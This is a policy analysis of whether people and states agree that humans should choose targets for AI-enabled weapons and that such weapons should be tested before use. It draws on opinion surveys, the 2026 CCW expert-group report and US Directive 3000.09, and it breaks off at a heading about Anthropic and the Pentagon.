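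Both groups spoke before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Pekarev writes that by 2024 people had come to see drones with AI as a normal part of conventional war. Estonians who discussed a hypothetical technology in 2021 might answer differently now, though it is hard to guess in which direction.

### American officers on tactics and strategy

Officers know what a targeting process involves, and some of them will have to decide whether to rely on autonomous weapons. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. Most were majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents, and many had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones. Lushenko calls the officers a convenience sample that does not represent the US armed forces (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military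 technologies*, 2023).

He assigned the officers at random to five groups. Four groups read about an AI system used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a scenario that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Everyone then rated their trust in the system and their support for it from 1 to 5.

Strategic use under machine oversight did worst, with trust 18.8% lower and support 18.3% lower than in the fifth group. Strategic use under human oversight reduced trust by 10.5%. Support was highest for tactical use under machine oversight, in which machines direct people during combat, though many civilians would find this combination alarming.

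This is the most direct survey evidence for the first supposed agreement, that humans should make the decisions in upper-level targeting. The officers were fairly open to machine control on the battlefield and much less open to it in planning a war. But each officer read only one scenario, so the results compare groups and do not show that any one officer would accept the tactical system and reject the strategic one.

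In Lushenko's scheme, strategic AI helps leaders match the aims of a war to the forces and resources they have. Tactical AI includes software, such as Project Maven, that sifts sensor data to produce targeting options faster. Target nomination therefore falls largely on the tactical side, where the officers were more supportive. The survey shows that officers want machines kept out of decisions about war strategy, but they may not object to machines proposing radars or command posts for attack.

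Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a second experiment from the same month and the same two colleges that covered only strategic decisions. He used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge a series of imaginary systems with randomly varied features, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which appears to describe the same experiment, puts the sample at nearly 100 officers. Each judged nine systems, so the sample is small even though it produced more than 800 ratings.

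The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise and left some control to humans. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and they trusted a system more if it was subject to oversight, especially international oversight. An American officer who wants international supervision may agree with a treaty campaigner more than the debate in Geneva suggests. However, the officers described what would make them trust a system, without saying that nobody should use one that lacked those features.

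Lushenko thinks these attitudes probably carry over from strategy to campaign planning and tactics, because senior officers have to connect all three. He also cites Miron and colleagues, who found that senior British officers draw on similar considerations at every level. Although the considerations may be similar, in his first experiment the same kind of officer judged tactical and strategic systems quite differently, so officers' answers about one level can't be assumed to apply to another.

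### AI researchers before the current systems

An older survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), covered people who could build such weapons. The team contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire between 16 September and 13 October 2019.

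Of the researchers surveyed, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on these weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online.

Like the public in 2026, these researchers objected far more to weapons that kill on their own than to other military software. But the questions were about which projects a researcher should work on, and a person can refuse to build a weapon without believing that every use of it is wrong. The researchers may also have distrusted the military. Those working in the United States rated how far they trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73 out of 3, while the American public rated it at 1.56.

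The survey has no question on target nomination, but a protest the year before suggests that some people in the industry cared about that stage. Zhang and colleagues note that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against the company's part in Project Maven, whose software does not fire weapons. The petition is little evidence of what other employees thought, and its signatories may have objected to any military work. Even so, the protest is an exception to the pattern in the public survey, where people who rejected autonomous killing readily accepted help with finding targets.

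### What respondents were told about testing

These surveys barely cover the second supposed agreement, that nobody should use a system before testing has shown that it works. The nine-country questionnaire gives no information about tests, error rates or reliability for any of its six uses. A respondent who rated target identification at 6 may have assumed that the armed forces had tested the software thoroughly, while another may have rated it at 2 because she assumed they hadn't. If both had read that the software had passed demanding trials, they might have given the same answer.

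The three statements about principled opposition don't help here, because they cover only moral objections. The researchers cite Horowitz and Maxey's finding that some of the public's opposition depends on the results people expect, but their own questionnaire did not measure that kind of opposition.

The questionnaire in *Adopting AI* (2023) comes a little closer to the subject. Respondents imagined autonomous weapons that need "no input from humans after activation" and said whether they would support this development. They also answered separate questions about how concerned they were for the safety of the armed forces operating the weapons and for the safety of civilians. Separating the two is sensible, since a weapon that is safe for its operators can still endanger civilians. But concern about safety is not necessarily a demand for testing, because a worried respondent might want better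 trials, a smaller area of operation or no such weapon at all.

Lushenko's surveys come closest to measuring views on reliability, because he defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected. In his first experiment, the officers supported the armed forces' adoption of machine-supervised tactical systems significantly more than they trusted those systems to work as expected.

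Lushenko suspects that officers feel obliged to support a form of warfare they have doubts about, because the plans of the US Army and Navy are based on it. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that everyone insists on proven reliability before use. But the officers may want the armed forces to develop the technology and expect trials to follow, and they did not have to say whether they would take an untested system into combat.

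The second experiment shows that precision matters to officers, but respondents had to take a system's stated precision on faith, much as the Delft participants did with the drone's 99% confidence. In practice, an officer would want to know who measured the precision, on what targets and in what weather. Lushenko recommends more testing and experimentation because the officers' trust was low, but the officers did not set this as a condition.

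None of these surveys asked the question directly, for example whether a commander should ever use a weapon that has passed its trials only in different terrain. Surveys could also usefully ask what respondents would accept if the enemy already had such a weapon. In the nine-country survey, people who worried more about the risks of AI (unemployment, voter manipulation, loss of control and threats to humanity's existence) were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and his colleagues suggest that some of them may see a dangerous technology as one that their own side must have. Faulty weapons were not among the risks, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people who worry about AI will want to wait for more testing.

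### The person who formally decides

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, 29 of them on security. They note that people tend to be more supportive where they think AI adds to human abilities, and more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten rights. This complicates every favourable answer about decision support, because software that identifies targets for somebody else to approve can easily seem to add to human abilities even when it replaces human judgement.

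How much checking that person does determines whether it deserves to, but the nine-country questionnaire doesn't specify the amount. Two respondents could both rate the use at 5 even if one pictures an analyst spending an afternoon on one radar site and the other pictures an officer going through a hundred suggestions in a morning.

Respondents may also overestimate how well a human in the loop can catch mistakes. Attitude surveys can't measure this, but experiments can, such as one in which West Point cadets identified targets with an algorithm's help. Researchers would want to repeat the survey question, stating the number of targets and the minutes available for each, before treating the public's 5.05 for target identification as consent to how armed forces actually select targets.

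## What states have agreed in international texts

A government commits itself more by accepting an international text than a person does by answering a survey. It accepts the text in public, usually after its lawyers have argued over single words, and other governments can quote the text back to it. The most important such text on autonomous weapons is a report that the GGE adopted in Geneva on 4 September 2026, after three years of work under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. The CCW's 128 parties include Austria and Brazil, which want a treaty, and the United States, Russia and India, which belong to the existing-law camp.

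### How consensus works

The GGE adopts a text without a vote if no party objects, which gives every state an effective veto, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes. No government blocked any clause in the September report, which is strong evidence that the clauses are a minimum they all accept.

The consensus is weak evidence of a shared purpose, because Turkey and Austria joined it for opposite reasons. On 4 September, shortly before the adoption, Turkey said it would join on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It repeated that the GGE's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting. A week later, Austria told the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference that the agreed elements must now serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol,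 according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The report was also easier to accept because it has no legal force. On 3 September, Portugal's delegate said that the group could be more flexible because it was "not negotiating a treaty" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A state may accept a sentence about testing in such a report but oppose the same sentence in a treaty.

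Omissions from a consensus text are harder to interpret than its contents. A paragraph in an earlier draft said states would refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed it, explaining that some delegations refused the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Cuba's delegate replied that most of the room had supported the paragraph, according to the afternoon transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The omission shows only that at least one delegation would probably have blocked the paragraph. Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deletions, as WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported.

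### From eleven principles to a detailed draft

In 2019, the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, most of which restate existing duties in general terms. The GGE's 2023 report went further by including training for operators and limits on targets, duration and area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024, in den Bosch gathered states' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had only provisional agreement, but it shows how much more detailed the discussion had become.

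| Subject | Guiding principles, 2019 | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and "human-machine interaction" should ensure lawful use | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" must keep the weapon's use and effects lawful |
| Targets, time and area | No specific limits | States should limit the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, and should allow attacks only on military objects within a defined perimeter |
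| Testing | Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment | States should test and evaluate the weapon, including through realistic simulations of its use |
| Predictability | No specific requirement | A ban on using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires |
| Training | No specific requirement | States should give commanders and operators guidance, training and instructions |

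The December draft comes closest to the first supposed agreement, that people should make the upper-level decisions, in its limits on targets, time and area, which someone has to set before launch. The draft would also have prohibited a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission. These clauses keep people in charge of target categories and rules, but a Harpy limited to two hours and a defined stretch of coast could satisfy all of them.

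No clause requires a person to nominate or approve each target. The closest one calls for a human to assess legal obligations, in particular regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. But it doesn't specify whether that person must assess the attack on a given radar or only the use of the Harpy over a given coast. Sari and the ICRC disagree about what an operator can verify before launch, but both could accept the clause.

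The second supposed agreement, on testing before use, has much more direct support. The December draft calls for testing "prior to potential deployment" so that people understand what a weapon can do, where it fails and what effects to expect in different circumstances. It also calls for a legal review of new weapons and of significant modifications to existing ones.

However, the testing clause uses the word "should" and sets no standard that a weapon must meet. The ban on unpredictable effects is stricter. A commander whose Harpy has flown only in desert trials would struggle to show that he could anticipate its effects over fishing villages, so the ban gives him a reason to demand tests in comparable conditions. But he could argue that a small area and a short flight keep the effects within limits, and the draft has no procedure for deciding whether he is right.

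### What changed before adoption

In July 2026, in den Bosch circulated a draft final report. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed it as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The ICRC singled out the provisions on testing, including trials in "realistic and variable operational environments", and argued that human control means little without them. It also wanted to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control.

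Its main complaints concerned targets. The July draft contained no ban on weapons that attack people, and it no longer included a provision limiting attacks to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC illustrates the second point with the example of a civilian bus that has temporarily carried soldiers. The bus may have been a lawful target when somebody wrote the target profile, but it may be back in civilian service when the weapon detects it. A warship is much less likely to change status. If the limit had survived, states would have agreed on a substantive upper-level rule about which kinds of target machines may be given.

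On 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch presented a revised draft with a small change that affects the purpose of testing. In the December version, states were to ensure that people *understood* a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The new wording required only that people *can* understand them because, in den Bosch said, understanding is difficult to ensure. He described the adopted report in the same terms a week later. The earlier wording required an armed force's officers to grasp how the weapon behaves, but the force could perhaps meet the later wording with a thorough test report that the officer launching the weapon had not read.

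The July draft had also listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability together. On 3 September, Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three. This matters for testing because trials can show how often a weapon hits the wrong vehicle without showing why, and an engineer who doesn't know why has less reason to trust the result when the terrain changes.

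The wording on human control also changed. In 2025, the United States had objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was neither a settled term nor a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The new phrase was "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. After the text was adopted, the United States called the paragraphs explaining the two concepts critical advances.

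So the long-standing opponent of the old phrase accepted a similar one, though it is less clear what the new phrase means. Italy told the preparatory committee that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Turkey had stated for the record that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct control in every phase. Panama regretted that the report lacked some practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, which the ICRC had asked states to preserve.

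When the final session ran over, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline. The report is therefore dated Friday 4 September, although the meeting ended early on Saturday, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes. The UN had not yet published the text when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement, but delegations described it to the preparatory committee the following week.

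In den Bosch listed the text's main parts: a characterisation of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law with related prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and rules on responsibility. Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down". Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

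France described several matters as absent and in need of further discussion, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters, and the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations. The United States also said that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications.

France's list weakens the evidence for both supposed agreements. States agree that somebody should be able to understand a weapon's effects before using it, but they have not agreed on what a test must look like or what happens after an update. If a Harpy passed its trials and then received new recognition software, two states that both insist on testing could disagree about whether it needs new trials.

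The gap on mission parameters is more surprising, because a rule that machines may not change their own orders looks like the easiest part of the first agreement to accept. A paragraph on the subject apparently remained in the text until the last evening. Turkey stated for the record that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised. France may have meant that the adopted report lacks detail on these limits, not that it omits them. Either way, the December clause is poor evidence of what all 128 states accept.

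### Targets that people have chosen, and software that proposes them

Paragraph 25 of the report describes which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapon systems. Just before the report was adopted, In den Bosch recorded how the group had understood the paragraph. On that understanding, whether a system counts depends on what it is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon that makes its own choice within a category of targets is still an autonomous weapon. The group treated such a category as different from a set of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

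In the radar example, the missile fired at the known radar on the hill falls outside the characterisation, and the Harpy searching for any hostile radar along the coast falls inside it. Munitions that can do both are harder to classify. The SPICE-250 would fall inside if judged by its ability to switch to another target, but might not if judged by its orders on a given day.

During the drafting, one delegation argued that when personnel have determined the target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human", according to a United Nations transcript. It wanted the exclusion to depend on who determines the target, and objected to a further condition about the moment of engagement. Its argument is close to the first supposed agreement because it treats the choice of target as the most important decision. But the delegation was arguing about which weapons need special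 rules, and did not propose that people must always choose the target.

The argument also assumes that the person has made a judgement. If an officer approves a list of radars proposed by software without checking it, personnel have still formally determined every target, so the missiles fired at those radars are not autonomous weapons under paragraph 25. The GGE gives far more attention to the Harpy, which attacks one radar from a library that specialists may have spent months compiling.

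SIPRI pointed out in its 2025 study of state positions that the rolling text's characterisation would not cover decision-support systems. The understanding that in den Bosch recorded in September 2026 does not change this. The December draft included measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons, so they would not apply to an officer who approves a decision-support system's list of radars without checking it.

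Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that this focus may let risky systems escape legal scrutiny. Their example is a decision-support system that leaves humans formally in charge but leads to many more civilian deaths. They would assess particular functions instead, since these range from the uncontroversial, such as planning a robot's path, to the controversial, such as recognising the faces of human targets.

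The states in Geneva have therefore not agreed that people must nominate targets, or that software may do so.

### The votes and the Review Conference

The number of states that want negotiations depends on the measure used. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of its membership. In October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to five. In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots reported at the time.

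A majority vote and a consensus text are evidence of different things. The October vote shows how isolated the objectors are, but a state can vote to negotiate without revealing which rules it wants. Some of the 163 states that voted in favor may want to ban every weapon that attacks people, and others may want little more than a binding version of the September report. The vote can't show that any of them wants people to nominate each target.

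The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, took place in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted it to set a one-year deadline for negotiating a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress.

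The conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. They are also to make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). This wording allowed states to start drafting without deciding what the draft would become.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Julien Thorneycroft, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, was pleased that work on an instrument would start after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding instrument. Nicole van Rooijen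 of Stop Killer Robots said putting off a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports.

Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules, according to the Guardian, as cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). More than 100 states favoured a treaty. The Ukrainian outlet lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, although Ukraine is fighting a war in which such weapons could be useful.

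The objectors had given their reasons to the preparatory committee in September. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. It also called human control important for complying with the law, but said that each state should decide what form it takes. The United States wanted more time to clarify how existing law applies, and suggested a multi-year mandate, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India worried about stigmatising new technologies and asked for a mandate long enough for systematic discussion. The two-year outcome is closer to these requests than to the campaigners' deadline.

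Russia's statement shows that a shared commitment to human control may require little of states. If each state decides for itself what counts as human control, one can require an officer to approve every target while another requires an officer only to approve the Harpy's library once a year, and both would be complying with the agreement.

### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even this limited agreement is notable because the United States and China are rivals in military AI. But it concerns a decision outside the targeting cycle and does not address who nominates conventional targets.

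The sentence also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could still base that decision on a warning that software produced and options that software ranked. A draft political declaration that the United States published in February 2023 addressed this by having states keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The version that other governments endorsed that November omitted the passage. The Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a 2024 international summit on military AI in Seoul, included similar wording, but China did not endorse that document.

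In late 2025, a large majority of the General Assembly supported a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that inform and carry out decisions about using nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed states voted against it. Governments more readily affirm that a human will decide than accept limits on the software that shapes the decision.

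### Texts that cover decision-support software

The November 2023 version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader than anything the GGE has adopted, because it applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. It is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree to give each system a well-defined use and to test its safety and effectiveness rigorously within that use and throughout its life. They also agree to train the people who use or approve each system to understand its limits and resist automation bias, and to have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences.

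More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, including Austria, which leads the call for a treaty, and the United States, which wrote the declaration and has resisted a treaty. Their agreement is some of the best evidence that both sides want armed forces to test a system before relying on it, and the agreement also covers software that proposes targets. China, Russia and India have not endorsed the declaration, so its support is narrower than a consensus in Geneva would be.

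The declaration is much less demanding about who should choose targets. It calls for informed judgement by the people who approve the use of AI systems, but it contains no rule that a person must nominate a target or examine each one that software has nominated. An armed force could endorse the declaration, test its targeting software well, train its officers and still let the software draw up the whole target list.

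The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts, but the states supporting them have changed. The Netherlands hosted the first summit with South Korea in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China endorsed its call to action; Russia was not invited. About sixty states endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed a declaration covering human responsibility, testing and training. The United States and China did not sign.

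The United States' refusal to sign in 2026 is weak evidence that it had turned against testing, because its own 2023 declaration contains much the same demand. A government can refuse to sign a text for many reasons, including who wrote it and what else is happening between the governments involved.

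## What national rules require

A government can accept the Geneva report of September 2026 without changing how it buys or uses weapons. Rules for a government's own forces are more informative, because officials have to follow them. The United States is a good test case because it has long resisted a treaty but has had a public policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. In 2016 no American statute dealt with these weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted that some analysts considered the directive de facto national policy. The paper also noted that supporters and opponents of a ban agreed that the weapons should be regulated if states did not ban them.

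The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not ban any category of weapon, as an official statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) confirmed. It also does not require a "human in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that this phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The revision added a flowchart and a working group to advise reviewers, but experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits.

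### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The missile fired at the known radar on the hill is therefore semi-autonomous, while a Harpy searching for any hostile radar along the coast is autonomous. The GGE made almost the same distinction in September 2026.

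Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means operational use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also under supervision
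- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a microwave beam that stalls an engine.

All three exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, so a ship's Phalanx gun can be exempt from the review. An autonomous weapon that attacks people, which the ICRC would ban outright, must be reviewed unless an earlier approval covers it or a senior official grants a waiver.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion covers most of the software used in upper-level targeting. A program that finds radars, ranks them and proposes them for attack applies no force, so the directive does not require a senior official to review it. The directive also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to suggest targets to its operator, as long as the operator decides which ones to select. It sets no minimum time for that decision, so an officer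 who accepts a suggestion within seconds has still selected the target.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows that the line between the two categories can be hard to apply. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, since nobody has looked at those tanks again.

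A second difficulty is that the American definition depends on how the armed forces mean to use a weapon. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, the chief executive of its American maker, Anduril, said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the Pentagon intends only that use, the drone counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The GGE goes by what a weapon can do, so it could count the same drone as autonomous.

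### What the reviewers check

Before development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers must verify the following points.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
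|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have confirmed this for the finished system, its doctrine and its training |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to limits that match the commander's intentions, or else breaks off or asks for more input | No separate check |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of risks to them | No separate check |
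| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
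| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

A weapon that uses AI must also comply with the Pentagon's principles for AI at both stages.

The US directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, types of target or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. The United States has imposed on itself a rule about modified weapons, a subject on which the GGE ran out of time. The rule also matters for the Harpy that has flown only over a desert. If the reviewers approved it for deserts, using it over a coast with fishing villages would probably count as a substantial change. Commanders must in any case use weapons consistently with their testing and certification, so an American commander would have a written rule to cite in refusing the attack. But the directive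 does not specify how large a change must be to count as substantial.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "unintended engagement", but not the central phrase. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement changes with the setting.

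The weapon must be designed to *allow* commanders and operators to exercise judgement. They do not have to approve every target or watch the weapon until it strikes, but they must use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed forces must also certify that operators have the necessary training. For the Harpy, choosing the signals in its library, the search area and the flight time could be enough to meet the requirement.

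The directive therefore supports human control mainly over the categories of target and the limits of an attack. Reviewers consider how people will exercise judgement in both planning and use, but no clause requires a person to nominate each target or to examine each target that software nominates.

### Testing, and the office that oversees it

The testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review, however the armed forces acquire them. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, run realistic trials and look for unexpected behaviour. After fielding a weapon, the armed forces collect data and test further changes. This is strong evidence for the supposed agreement on testing, because a government that opposes a treaty has ordered its own forces to test weapons before using them.

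However, the directive sets no pass mark for the tests. They must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. Under the directive's definition of failure, reducing the risk of unintended attacks means bringing it to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level. One under secretary is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures.

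Much of the oversight falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the services that buy the weapons. The office oversees testing standards, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether weapons under its oversight have met the standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number. The administration then proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds in the request for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The services still have to test their weapons, but an independent office with fewer people can check less of their work, which would weaken the requirement in practice without any change to the directive.

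The Pentagon is also changing how it chooses autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, its two leaders wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the armed forces buy in quantity. They also promised not to declare systems ready "on paper". This could mean harder tests than before, but if a weapon is first shown to work in combat, the evidence comes too late for anyone who wants proof before use. The directive counts even a prototype as fielded once it enters operational use, so the usual testing has to come before that.

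A Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a similar command and give it authority over its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This would let the organisation that most wants the weapons help decide whether they work.

### Waivers and revisions

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still be tested and legally reviewed, but senior officials no longer check that this has been done. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. The directive binds only the Defense Department, and Human Rights Watch noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

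The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for testing, reliable systems and accountable commanders. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

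Rules about procedure can change even faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September. Lawyers should now finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the weapon. Avoiding duplicate work is sensible. Whether ten days is enough depends on how thorough the test data are, especially for a weapon that recognises targets by machine learning.

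In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the existing review process into law, making it harder to change. The draft would also require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel *exercise* appropriate levels of judgement, while the directive mainly requires designs that allow them to. Operators would need to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. A repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.

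The draft would ban AI and autonomy from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Here too, the legislators reserved the final decision for people but not the earlier choice of targets. The committee's draft becomes law only if both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it.

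### Britain, China, Russia and Belgium

Britain's policy is close to the American one. In a 2022 paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Such involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so a Harpy with a defined area and flight time might qualify. The policy mainly concerns engagement and the limits people set for it. A 2024 ministry directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, includes testing requirements and applies to AI across defence. It therefore covers software that the American directive leaves out, though requiring tests of targeting software is different from requiring people to choose the targets.

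China's 2022 working paper for the GGE proposes international rules and is not an order to Chinese forces. It would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes by five features, including that no human has control at any point in the mission, that the weapon cannot be stopped and that it can evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover very few weapons and would not cover a Harpy that does not learn. The proposal concerns engagement and leaves open who nominates targets. It is also weak evidence of how China tests its own weapons.

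Russia's statement to the preparatory committee was even more general. It left the form of human control to each state and concerned responsibility and the law, but contained no specific rule for upper-level targeting, engagement or testing.

States that favour a treaty do not necessarily have stricter rules about upper-level targeting. In 2018 Belgium's parliament passed a resolution asking the government to work for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons and to ensure that Belgian forces never use them. At the engagement level, this goes much further than the American directive. But the resolution is a political request, not a statute, and it concerns weapons that attack on their own rather than software that proposes targets to an officer.

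### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

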